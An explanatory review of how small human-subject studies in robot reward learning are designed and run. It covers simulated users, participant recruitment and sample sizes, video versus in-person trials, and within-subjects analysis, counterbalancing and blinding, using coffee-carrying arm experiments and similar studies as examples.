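# Small human-subject studies in robot reward learning: how they are run and what they can show

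## What is a robot reward-learning experiment, and why does it need people?

Robot reward learning is an area of robotics and machine learning in which a robot estimates what a person wants from that person's input, instead of following an objective that an engineer wrote by hand. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each robot behaviour a number, with higher numbers for behaviour closer to what the person wants. An experiment in this area tests a method for inferring the reward function from the input. Usually the claim is that a new method recovers the reward more accurately than an older one, from fewer answers, or with less effort from the person.

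Most of this testing involves no people. Researchers write a program that stands in for the person, use it to develop the method, and recruit a small group of volunteers, often between eight and thirty, near the end.

A common example is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine a person teaching the arm by demonstrating the task. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but the demonstrated paths pass a nearby laptop at varying distances because it is hard to control everything at once. Later the arm keeps the cup upright but travels uncomfortably close to the laptop. It is impossible to tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person didn't care about the laptop or cared but failed to show it.

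### The reward as a weighted sum

Most researchers in the field assume that the reward is linear:

R(trajectory) = w · φ(trajectory)

A trajectory is one complete motion of the arm, stored as a series of positions. The symbol φ (phi) stands for a list of features, which are measured properties of the motion. For the coffee task, Merker and colleagues use four: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. They sum each feature's values along the path. The symbol w stands for a list of weights, one per feature, that express how much the person cares about each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products.

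*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing better questions to ask people, uses a similar coffee-delivery task. It gives a weight of −2.0 to each point of the path that lies above electronics, −1.0 to path length, and −0.1 each to fruit and accessories. A direct path of length 10 that has 3 points above the laptop would get a reward of −2.0 × 3 − 1.0 × 10 = −16. A detour of length 13 that crosses no objects would get −13, so the detour scores higher. For someone who cared a quarter as much about electronics, with a weight of −0.5, the direct path would score −11.5 and be the better choice. The weights work as exchange rates. With the paper's weights, keeping one point of the path off the laptop is worth two extra units of length.

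Researchers often choose the features in advance, which leaves only w to learn. But if the person cares about something that no feature measures, the learned reward will not include it, however much feedback they give.

### Four kinds of feedback

People can reveal their weights in several ways. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, often by guiding the robot's arm by hand. In a correction, the person changes a motion the robot is already making, for instance with a push. In a comparison, the person chooses which of two motions they prefer. In a rating, the person scores a single motion. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10.

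Each has drawbacks. In *APReL*, which describes a software library for learning from comparisons, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out that demonstrations are difficult to collect on a robot with many joints, that physically correcting a robot can be unsafe, and that ratings take more mental effort than comparisons. Comparisons, however, provide very little information, at most one bit per answer. A correction may provide more, but it can be hard to tell what the person meant to correct. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) observe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a person who drags the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could have been the reason for the correction.

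One scheme covers most of this input. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. For a comparison, the options are the two motions on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the motions the person could have shown, and for a correction, all the pushes the person could have given. This is useful for experiments because a single rule for how people choose then applies to many kinds of feedback, and a program can follow that rule.

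### How researchers build a simulated user

A simulated user is a program that generates feedback from a known reward function by a fixed rule. To build one, a researcher first draws a weight vector w. Tung and colleagues drew 1,000 vectors at random, grouped them into ten clusters and kept the centre of each cluster, which gave them ten simulated users with clearly different preferences.

The researcher then needs motions to ask about. For the coffee scene, Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 paths, ten random variations for each of 5,000 pairs of start and end positions. The program computes the features of each option in a question and multiplies them by the drawn weights to get that option's reward.

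The last step is to sample an answer. A program that always picked the option with the higher reward would never make a mistake, and people do make mistakes. Researchers therefore mostly use the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β, the rationality coefficient. For a comparison between paths A and B:

P(choose A) = exp(β · R(A)) / [exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))]

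Say the detour around the laptop has reward 2 and the direct path has reward 1. With β = 1 the program picks the detour with probability e² / (e² + e¹), about 0.73, so it gives the "wrong" answer roughly one time in four. With β = 5 the figure is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁵), about 0.993, or one wrong answer in 150. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. Mistakes also become more common as the options get closer in reward, which seems right for people too:

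| β | Better option chosen, rewards 2 and 1 | Better option chosen, rewards 2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% |

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, and otherwise assuming as little as possible about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. The derivation supports the rule as a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people follow it.

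The learning method typically applies the same formula in reverse. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the detour is worth 2 and the direct path 1, or the other way round. The user picks the detour. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 73% if the method assumes β = 1, and to 99.3% if it assumes β = 5. A high assumed β therefore makes learning fast, but it also makes a single mistaken choice more misleading. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. Tung and colleagues and many others cap the length of w for this reason. It also means that a value of β from one study means little in another that scales its features differently.

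Researchers adapt the recipe to other kinds of feedback and error. To imitate a demonstrator who forgets the laptop, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. In one set of simulations they use 80 for the features the demonstrator attends to and 0 for the rest, so the laptop can have a large weight without affecting the demonstrations. Metz and colleagues produce ratings by sorting the rewards of many motions into ten bins of equal width. To produce corrections, they run a well-trained controller from the same starting point as the original motion and keep its attempt only if it earns more reward. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues simulate a person whose pushes are noisy and biased, so that the cup drifts towards the person's body. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), each scripted user has its own weight vector,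 and the researchers can switch on labelling mistakes for all of them.

### Why simulation comes first

The main advantage of a simulated user is that the researcher chooses its reward function at the start and can check after every answer how close the estimate has come. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, explain that developing a reward-learning algorithm takes experiments with a known ground-truth reward, meaning the reward function that researchers treat as correct when they score a learned one. A real user's reward function is generally unknown.

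Simulation also makes it easier to run many trials. In a follow-up on the coffee task, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared ten methods and variants across twenty configurations with five random seeds each, or about a thousand learning runs. The twelve people in the same paper answered 960 comparisons in total. Metz and colleagues, who chose simulation for scale and reproducibility, built datasets of 10,000 items and generated five separate versions to check that their results did not depend on one lucky sample.

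A third advantage is control. A researcher can test two methods on exactly the same simulated user, who hasn't grown tired or learned anything in between. The researcher can also set the user's attention to the laptop to zero without changing anything else, which is impossible with a volunteer.

### What a simulated user cannot test

A simulation can show that a method recovers people's weights if they choose by a particular rule. That condition is easy to overlook because the same rule is often used both to generate the answers and to interpret them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, some comparisons come with an explanation that names the feature the robot is unsure about. The simulated user then answers based on that feature alone, as the learning method assumes. The simulation therefore can't show whether a person who hears the explanation will ignore the other features, and one participant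 in the later user study preferred to keep balancing the features.

Simulation also cannot show whether people understand what the robot is asking. Merker and colleagues note that their own simulations could not capture whether real users understand a robot's feedback well enough to act on it. When they ran the study with people, participants who had only watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified which feature it had wrong. A simulated demonstrator does not have this difficulty because the program receives the relevant feature as an input. In Tung and colleagues' simulated navigation task, a rival method that showed randomly generated routes was competitive on accuracy. But people found its routes harder to interpret, which a simulated user would not reveal because it processes every route as a list of feature values.

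Someone who pushes a robot arm down towards the table may accidentally tilt the cup it is holding, as Losey and colleagues illustrate. A programmer can add noise to simulated pushes, but has to guess its size and direction. Metz and colleagues call for human-subject studies to determine such values. Even if the noise level is right, people's answers may depart from the Boltzmann rule in ways that no value of β reproduces.

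Finally, people have opinions about the robot and about the process of teaching it. In the demonstration study by Merker and colleagues, the method that named the uncertain feature produced the best rewards, but only five of the twelve participants preferred it. Five others preferred to watch the robot's attempt first, and two wanted no guidance. A simulation could not have predicted this split, because simulated users have no preferences about how they teach.

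### The two-stage paper

These strengths and gaps have led to a standard format, in which a small user study follows a simulation benchmark. In a typical example, Tung and colleagues first compared their method with its rivals on ten simulated users in three tasks, one of them the coffee delivery. They then recruited 25 people on a university campus, who answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods. The team omitted one rival from the user study because it had performed much like another in simulation and they wanted to spare participants fatigue.

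Some papers stop after the first stage. Ngui and colleagues generated all the feedback for their experiments themselves and list a user study as future work. Stopping there is reasonable for a new idea, as long as readers take the results as a claim about the algorithm.

Papers that go on to the second stage describe it in a few recurring terms. A condition is one of the methods or interfaces being compared. Each participant tries every condition in a within-subjects design, but only one in a between-subjects design. A single study can combine the two designs. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), each group of participants taught just one task but used all four learning algorithms. In a familiarisation phase, participants practise with the robot or interface before the researchers collect the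 data they analyse. In the first user study by Losey and colleagues, ten people practised by pushing the arm when it carried a cup too close to them, before moving on to the measured tasks, which included steering the arm away from a laptop.

Parts of the simulation often remain in the second stage. Losey and colleagues could not see their participants' real objectives, so they chose an objective themselves and showed people the motion it implied. Assigning a goal gives researchers a known objective to check the results against, but it means they are studying people who pursue someone else's preference. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues kept more of the simulation. Each task began with flawed demonstrations from a simulated demonstrator, identical for every participant, and the researchers told the learning method which feature those demonstrations had neglected. The twelve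 participants only answered comparisons. Their results are therefore evidence about how people answer such questions, while the evidence that the method can spot the neglected feature comes, in that paper, from simulation.

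## How many people take part, and where are they recruited?

Roughly half of the published papers on preference-based reinforcement learning involve no participants except their own authors, according to a review of 45 papers from 2012 to 2024 in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024). In this large branch of reward learning, a robot (usually a simulated one) learns by trial and error to score well on a reward function estimated from comparisons.

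Muslimani and Taylor found the papers by searching Google for three phrases, including "preference learning", and looking through the works that cite two popular papers in the area. They kept conference, journal and workshop papers, but left out papers that existed only as preprints, anything on large language models, and purely theoretical work. The search was sensible but not a systematic review, and its terms would miss many papers on demonstrations or physical corrections.

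They report that fewer than half of the papers tested the algorithm on outsiders. Their published list has 22 entries marked yes and 23 marked no, but one paper appears under both. Without the duplicate, the share is either 21 or 22 out of 44, so "about half" is safer. The list gives a participant count for 18 of the 22 entries marked yes. These 18 studies had between 4 and 143 participants, with a median of 19, and half of them had between 10 and 22.

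Only 41% of the studies with outside participants included non-experts, which works out to nine papers, a fifth of the original 45. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) repeat the under-half figure in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* and call the gap alarming, but two of them did the original count, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Thirteen participant groups

The table below is an illustrative sample, mostly from 2025 and 2026, not a systematic count. In one of the smaller studies, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers chose between pairs of animations of a simulated arm opening a window. The screen also showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so the choices were not entirely the volunteers' own. The paper also includes experiments on a physical arm, but a program supplied all the preferences for those.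 When a paper mentions both human feedback and a real robot, it is worth checking whether people gave the feedback in the real-robot experiments.

Studies with physical robots are of similar size. In *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm wiped down eight people in a simulated bed bath, and eleven others compared two ways of telling the arm that it was pressing too hard. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 14 people ranked the ways an arm handed them objects and the gestures of Blossom, a small social robot. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 15 people to correct an arm while it put away groceries or scooped almonds. Its method is imitation learning, which copies actions without estimating a reward function, but it makes the same practical demands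 on participants.

The largest study in the sample, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), used two separate groups. First, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a wheeled home robot, by trying out videos, sounds and head movements. The researchers learned a set of features from those choices, then recruited 42 new people to rank behaviours, which let them check whether the features suited anyone besides the first group. The only participants recruited from a robot's intended users were the ten adults with paralysis in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026).

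| Study | People | Who they were | What they worked with | Workload, time and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2025 | 5 | Volunteers | Animations on a screen | Budget of 400 comparisons |
| Kharyal and colleagues, 2026 | 8 | 4 men, 4 women | Simulated robots | 100 ratings per task, one or two tasks |
| Madan and colleagues, 2025 (bathing) | 8 | No visible mobility limitations | Physical arm | Two methods |
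| Shankar and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | Adults with paralysis, from a disability registry | Videos of a physical robot | Three methods, the longest capped at 30 minutes |
| Madan and colleagues, 2025 (feedback) | 11 | Aged 21–28, no mobility limitations | Physical arm | Two postures, two kinds of feedback |
| Merker and colleagues, 2026 (demonstrations) | 12 | – | Demonstrations | – |
| Merker and colleagues, 2026 (comparisons) | 12 | – | Comparisons | About 80 comparisons each |
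| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 14 (15 recruited, 1 excluded) | Non-experts, mean age 30 | Physical arm | Two hours, paid |
| Dennler and colleagues, 2024 | 14 | Aged 19–32 | Physical arm and Blossom | Five minutes per method and robot, $10 gift card |
| Muslimani and Taylor, 2024 | 16 | 12 with a background in AI or machine learning | Simulated robots, in person | 1–1.5 hours per task |
| Tung and colleagues, 2026 | 25 | Recruited on a university campus | Comparisons | Six comparisons per task and method |
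| Dennler and colleagues, 2025 (design) | 25 | 12 men, 10 women, 3 nonbinary | Physical Kuri robot | About 18 minutes of designing, $20 gift card |
| Dennler and colleagues, 2025 (ranking) | 42 | New participants | Robot behaviours to rank | Ten rankings of five behaviours |

These studies often collect many more data points than they have participants. The 25 Kuri designers tried about 73 behaviours each, or roughly 1,800 in all. That is plenty for training a model, but the data reflect the preferences of only 25 people.

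### Why the numbers stay low

Time is the most obvious limit on sample size. Smith and colleagues spent two hours with each of their 15 participants, or 30 hours with the robot arm before any analysis. Muslimani and Taylor's study needed only a screen but still took between 19 and 28.5 hours. Three of its 16 participants did both tasks, making 19 sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours, and a researcher went through the instructions with each person.

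Participants spent little of that time watching robots. Each clip lasted about two seconds, and a task took only 40 or 48 comparisons per algorithm. A good part of the session presumably went on training, because after every batch of eight or ten comparisons the simulated robot had to practise for thousands of steps before it had new behaviour to show. Muslimani and Taylor deliberately picked two easy tasks, swinging up a pole and balancing it, to keep the session shorter for participants.

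With harder tasks, researchers may have to train the robot on data from people other than the participants. Smith and colleagues wanted people to correct both a robot that had not been trained on corrections and one that had already been through a round of correction. Retraining during the session would have taken too long and given every participant a different robot, so they trained the second version on corrections from experts, and participants never worked with a robot that had learned from their own.

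A physical robot adds further delays. In the handover task used by Dennler and colleagues, each motion lasted nine seconds and each ranking covered three motions. Someone who watched each motion once and decided instantly could complete eleven rankings in the five minutes allotted to each method. In the same paper, 100 simulated users per algorithm each completed thirty rankings, which a simulated user can do in an instant. Teams also can't easily run sessions in parallel, since most have one robot of a given kind and one or two people who can operate it safely.

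People also tire. One of the three methods that Shankar and colleagues tested required 153 comparisons to cover every pair of robot settings in every context. They stopped each participant after 30 minutes, and participants had completed an average of 41 comparisons by then. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

Ethics approval adds a fixed amount of work. Universities normally require it before a study with people can begin, and it covers a particular procedure and a particular group of participants. Local rules can narrow the group further. *Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence* (He, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports an in-person study of where a robot should look as it passes someone in a hallway. The researchers' university barred outside visitors under its COVID-19 policy, so all 36 participants came from the lab and the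 university premises.

Custom also affects sample size. Shankar and colleagues describe ten participants as typical for studies that involve hard-to-recruit clinical groups in designing robots, but acknowledge that the number limits what they can generalise. Their defence makes sense for people with paralysis, but is harder to apply to students, whom a university lab can recruit easily. The fact that ten is typical also doesn't show that it is enough.

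### Who volunteers

The easiest people to recruit are young. The 14 participants in the handover and gesture study were aged 19 to 32, with a median of 24. The 11 who compared feedback methods for Madan and colleagues were aged 21 to 28, and 35 of the 36 people in the hallway study were between 18 and 25. Smith and colleagues' participants varied more in age, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 12.5 years.

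Many also have technical training. Of the 16 people in Muslimani and Taylor's study, 12 worked or studied in AI or machine learning and one more in another part of computer science. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, asked recruits to rate their experience with robotics in general and with controlling robot arms, and dropped the one person who gave the maximum on both. The remaining 14 averaged 1.3 out of 5 for robotics and 0.5 for controlling robot arms. "Non-expert" can therefore refer to anyone outside the research team or only to people with almost no experience controlling robot arms.

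Eight of the groups in the table had a combined total of 65 men, 65 women and 10 nonbinary people. Individual studies can still be skewed. For example, eight of the eleven participants in the feedback comparison were men, as were 27 of the 36 in the hallway study.

How much the choice of participants matters depends on the claim. If every participant uses two algorithms and one of them learns better from nearly everyone, it is a fairly minor problem that the participants are all students, because each person's results with one algorithm are compared with their own results with the other. The choice matters much more for a claim that teaching the robot is easy. People who train machine-learning models for a living may find it natural to answer dozens of near-identical questions for a program. They may also guess what the program needs and answer accordingly.

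Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age, education or computing background, and took this as encouraging evidence that non-experts of many kinds could use their method. But only three participants were over 30 and only three came from outside computing, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

A narrow sample can also make the robot worse for people who use it after the study. When researchers learn features from participants, as Dennler and colleagues did with their 25 Kuri designers, the participants' interests shape what the robot can represent. Their training procedure pulls together behaviours that a person chose to try and pushes them away from behaviours the same person ignored. If nobody in the group cared about how loud a sound was, the procedure would not train the features to separate loud sounds from quiet ones, and they would serve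 a later user who is sensitive to noise less well. The fresh group of 42 was a test for such problems, but it could reveal them only if the new people differed from the first group in what they cared about.

### Recruiting the intended users

Assistive robots are a common motivation for reward learning, but study volunteers rarely resemble the people these robots are meant for. Shankar and colleagues, however, recruited ten people with physical disabilities from an existing registry. Their conditions included spinal cord injury, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. Their average age was 45, and their average score on a standard clinical scale of physical independence was 48 out of 91, which means that many needed help washing, dressing or moving from a bed to a chair.

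The entry conditions still selected for some users over others. Participants had to speak English, have finished high school, and be able to watch videos and give feedback by speech, text or some accessible substitute. In practice, everyone could speak or type. They scored almost the maximum on the scale's cognitive part and rated their comfort with technology at 4.4 out of 5. The paper acknowledges that people with more severe speech impairments might fare worse, because speech recognition errors would affect the robot's behaviour. Even so, the study could show how few comparisons these users were able to complete in half an hour, which a student sample might well have hidden.

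Madan and colleagues found a cheaper way to involve the intended population, which was to survey them. They recruited 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of them with mobility limitations or disabilities, through the company Tetra Insights. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 regions of the body. The team then turned the answers into force limits for their simulated users:

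comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × sensitivity ratio

The pain limit for each body part comes from earlier biomechanical research. The sensitivity ratio is how often respondents selected that part as acceptable to touch, divided by how often they selected the most popular part. If people chose the upper arm most often and the abdomen half as often, the upper arm's limit would be 70% of its pain threshold and the abdomen's would be 35% of its own.

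This bases the simulation partly on answers from the people the robot is for, which is not true of most simulated users. But the formula assumes that people tolerate proportionally less force on parts of the body that fewer people want touched, and the survey did not measure force. Madan and colleagues note that what people say about touch can differ from how it feels, depending on pressure, speed and duration. Trying the robot on the same kind of people would help, but the eight who lay down for the bed bath had no visible mobility limitations. Starting with them is defensible on safety grounds, since they can presumably move away from an arm that presses too hard. It leaves open whether the robot suits someone who can't, which Madan and colleagues list as future work.

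### Crowdsourcing and video

The alternative to recruiting people near the lab is to pay strangers online. The hallway study by He and colleagues did both, though it involved no reward learning. They posted 12 short videos of a simulated robot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for money, and paid $2 to each person who completed the set. They accepted 233 people. The payments totaled $466, slightly less than the $500 in gift cards that the 25 Kuri designers received.

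Nobody watches online participants, so researchers need another way to tell whether they are paying attention. He and colleagues asked whether the robot had gone left or right at the end of a video. They rejected 15 responses, about 6% of the total, because they were incomplete or had the wrong answer. Someone who guesses has an even chance of passing this question, so some inattentive people probably got through.

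For the in-person version, 36 people each walked down a hallway towards a robot 12 times. The researchers repeated a trial whenever someone walked too fast or the robot failed to detect them. The robot kept its head still, looked along its path, or glanced at the person for a fifth of a second or about half a second. After each trial, participants rated statements, such as one about whether the robot had noticed them.

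On this measure of feeling noticed, the online and in-person studies broadly agreed. Online, at least one of the two glances generally scored higher than the other behaviours in each hallway situation, but which glance did best varied. In person, both glances scored higher than both alternatives in all three situations, so the smaller group produced the more consistent pattern. The physical robot can't be given sole credit for this, because online participants rated on a three-point scale and in-person participants on a five-point scale, and the in-person group was almost entirely under 26. Still, a glance is probably easier to notice from a robot about to cross your path than in a video, and noise from hard-to-notice glances can offset much of the advantage of a larger sample.

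Shankar and colleagues cite more general evidence, a 2006 comparison of live and video trials and a 2025 meta-analysis, and conclude that people form similar opinions of a robot on video and in person as long as its task is fairly simple. They therefore kept the task in their study simple. The robot fetched objects in a kitchen and put them down near the user, but it did not feed the user or hand anything over. Participants saw the recordings from above and from the user's viewpoint. Video also ensured that everyone judged identical behaviour.

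Even within a simple task, some preferences should be easier to judge from video than others. The study covered the robot's speed, how often it announced what it was doing, and how close it came. People can tell from a recording whether a robot makes too many announcements. It is less certain that they can tell whether it comes too close, because it isn't physically near them.

The kind of feedback a study collects often determines whether it can recruit online, before cost is considered. People can give comparisons, ratings, rankings and written comments through a browser, because they only have to watch and respond. They have to be next to the robot to push its arm off course, guide it by hand, or report that it is pressing too hard on their stomach. Steering a robot from a distance could work over the internet, but the participants in Smith and colleagues' study used a SpaceMouse, a desktop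 device for controlling movement and rotation in three dimensions, which few people have at home.

Researchers can run a demonstration study on a screen by having participants watch the teaching instead of doing it. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration*, showed people a simulated instructor teaching a simulated humanoid robot. People thought better of the demonstrations when the robot imitated the instructor's movements as it watched, although the quality of the demonstrations was the same throughout and the robot was not learning anything. The result concerns how people judge teaching they observe. It does not show what they would demonstrate themselves, or how well.

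## How is a session run, from practice to the final questionnaire?

In most user studies in reward learning, participants consent, hear the instructions and practise. They then work through a block of measured tasks with each method, fill in a questionnaire after each block, and compare the methods at the end. The demonstration study by Merker and colleagues, in which twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee, has all of these steps.

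### Twelve people and a mug of coffee

The researchers wanted to know what a robot should tell a person when it is still unsure about one feature after earlier demonstrations. They recruited six women and six men with a mean age of 28.5, who rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average. After consenting, each participant practised guiding a Franka research robot arm by hand. The researchers told them that the robot was learning to carry a mug across a table and was "bad at this task".

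The researchers then gave participants four objectives, one for each feature of the coffee task: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics, and away from people. The ground-truth reward weighted all four features equally. They asked participants to make each demonstration as specific as possible to whatever the robot didn't understand.

The three conditions differed in what happened before each request. In the unguided condition, the experimenter read out a request to show the robot how to move the mug to the edge of the table. In the rollout condition, the arm first carried the mug according to its current reward function. In the explanation condition, the message named a feature that the robot was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked the person to focus on it.

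The three conditions can be arranged in six orders, and two people followed each order. Every condition began with a familiarisation phase in which the mug's tilt was the neglected feature and the participant gave three practice demonstrations. Participants then gave three demonstrations for each of two measured tasks. The neglected feature was distance to people in the first task and distance to the laptop in the second. Participants finished each condition by filling in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. After the last condition, they chose the method they preferred overall.

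Each person therefore gave 27 demonstrations, of which 18 counted, for a total of 216 across the study. Demonstrations averaged about 16 seconds, so the main result is based on roughly five minutes of teaching per person.

### From demonstrations to a result

To score a participant on a task, the team added the three new demonstrations to a fixed set of initial ones and learned a reward function from both. They then measured how well the paths this function ranked highest did on the ground-truth reward. The outcome was the change in that score, divided by the gap between the worst and best available paths. Because the learning procedure has a random component, they ran it 100 times and took the median.

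Averaging the two tasks leaves three scores per person, or 36 in all. These are not 36 independent observations, since someone who is good at guiding the arm will tend to do well in every condition. Merker and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed-effects model:

score = effect of condition + effect of position + participant's own level + noise

Position means whether the condition came first, second or third, and it accounts for any general improvement or fatigue over the session. The participant's own level is a random effect. The model assumes that these levels follow a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. The estimated effect of condition is therefore adjusted for both participant and position.

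On average, the reward improved by 0.021 with explanations, but worsened by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. Explanations did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and the two alternatives did not differ significantly from each other.

However, the learning method also treated the demonstrations differently across conditions. In the explanation condition, it assumed that people had attended to the named feature and largely neglected the others, and it assumed the opposite for the initial demonstrations. In the other conditions, it weighted all demonstrations equally, because nobody had directed participants' attention to a particular feature and the researchers could not verify what participants had focused on.

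Merker and colleagues tested how much the special weighting mattered. Without it, the explanation condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. When they applied it to all three conditions, the explanation condition was still ahead, but no difference was significant (all p ≥ 0.183). The study therefore supports the combination of naming a feature and weighting the answers accordingly, but it doesn't show that hearing the explanation led people to give better demonstrations. Part of the weighting doesn't require an explanation, because a robot that has identified which feature the initial demonstrations neglected could discount them on that feature without telling anyone.

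The explanations changed what people did. When the message named distance to people, participants' average distance was 0.418 on the paper's scale, close to the 0.412 without guidance, but the standard deviation across participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues found that people had read the message in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. Performance on the features that the message didn't name also became more variable, which fits the assumption that people paid less attention to them.

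The researchers also made sure that the explanation named the right feature every time. This let them study the effect of a correct explanation, but the sessions with the twelve participants did not test the algorithm that detects neglected features. A wrong explanation would direct people to a feature the robot had already learned, and the weighting would then discount useful information about the others.

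The average workload score was 25.6 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout, and the differences were not significant. This is unsurprising because everyone guided the same arm the same number of times. The researchers suspect that explanations would save effort by reducing how many demonstrations people need to give, but a session with a fixed number of demonstrations can't test this.

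The participants' reasons help explain why their preferences were so divided. Some of the five who chose the rollout found it easier to repair a path they had just seen than to act on a description of the problem. One of the two chose no guidance because knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it.

### Each person as their own control

Most of the comparisons described so far use a within-subjects design, in which every participant tries every condition. People vary a great deal in how well they teach a robot, so if twelve participants were split into three groups, one group could easily end up with the best teachers. When everyone tries every condition, a skilled participant raises the scores for all the conditions, and researchers can compare each person's scores across them. This also lets a small sample detect smaller effects.

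Studies in which each person tries every method get the full benefit of that design only if the analysis keeps each person's scores together. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) had 17 people at Purdue University's College of Engineering play two computer games with two learning methods. In one game they taught a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle, and in the other they taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate. The new method used only the direction of each correction. The older method also used the correction's size, measured by how long the participant held down a key.

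In the arm game, participants succeeded in 97.65% of rounds with the new method and 80% with the old one. The paper reports a t-score of 2.25 and a p-value of 0.031. The published means and standard deviations give these same values if one treats the results as coming from 34 different people, so the researchers appear to have run a within-subjects study but analysed it as a between-subjects one. This usually makes a test more cautious, so it is not a reason to doubt the result, but it does not use all the information the design provides.

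The main drawback of a within-subjects design is that earlier conditions affect how participants perform in later ones. Participants get better at the task, but they also tire. By the start of the third condition in the mug study, each participant had already given 18 demonstrations, including practice. Participants also remember things from one condition that help or hinder them in the next, which researchers call carry-over.

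People who try every condition can also work out what the researchers are comparing much more easily than people who try only one. Participants in the mug study could hardly have missed the contrast between a robot that named its problem and one that gave no information. Participants who guess that the more elaborate version is the new one may try harder with it or rate it higher.

### What changing the order can fix

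The standard way to deal with order effects is counterbalancing, in which different participants try the conditions in different orders. With three conditions, a team can use all six orders, as Merker and colleagues did. Four conditions have 24 possible orders and five have 120, and a small study has too few participants to cover them all.

A Latin square is a shorter list of orders. It has as many orders as there are conditions, and each condition appears once in every position. For four conditions, one Latin square is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. With twelve participants, each order would be used three times. In this square, each condition also comes immediately after every other condition exactly once. That isn't true of the more obvious list of ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders.

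Counterbalancing works when being second has the same effect on every condition. Suppose method A would score 10 and method B 6 with fresh participants, and half the participants start with each. If practice adds 2 points to whichever method comes second, both averages rise by 1 and the difference is still 4. But if people learn something from using A that adds 4 points to B, and learn nothing from using B that helps with A, B's average rises to 8 and the difference shrinks to 2, even though the orders are balanced.

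| Effect of order | Average for A | Average for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Second method gains 2 points | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| B gains 4 points after A, but A gains nothing after B | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The mug study was open to this kind of carry-over. The neglected features were the same in every condition and came in the same sequence, people first and laptop second. In three of the six orders, the explanation condition came before the unguided one, so six of the twelve participants had already heard both features named when they reached the unguided tasks. They could have guessed that the robot was neglecting the same features again. The unguided tasks could not have given the other six a similar hint about the explanation condition.

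If participants made this guess, it probably improved their unguided demonstrations and made explanations look less useful than they were. That bias would weaken the evidence for the paper's main finding, which is reassuring, but it might also help explain why the conditions did not differ significantly under equal weighting. The position term in the model can't correct for this bias, because the term gives every condition the same adjustment for coming second or third.

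One way to check for carryover is to analyze only the first condition each person tried, which no earlier condition could have affected. This makes the comparison between-subjects and, in the mug study, leaves only four people per condition. Another option is to use a different neglected feature in each condition, so that hints from one don't help in the next. The features then need counterbalancing too, because some may be easier to teach than others.

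Counterbalancing is often slightly uneven. Jin and colleagues varied the order of the two games and of the two methods, which makes four combinations. Their 17 participants couldn't be divided evenly among four groups, but one extra person is unlikely to matter much.

### Should participants know which method they are using?

Jin and colleagues did not tell participants which method was running. Both methods used the same keys, so participants could not identify the method from the screen. This is called blinding, and it makes it harder for participants to favour the researchers' own method. Ten of the 17 said afterwards that the robot was much "smarter" with the new method, an opinion they must have formed from its behaviour.

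But blinding may also have put the older method at a disadvantage. How long participants held down a key affected only the older method, and participants who didn't know which method was running couldn't know whether to be careful about this. Someone who had bought a robot that used the older method would presumably know that the size of a correction mattered. Some of the older method's failures may therefore come from uncertainty that the study created.

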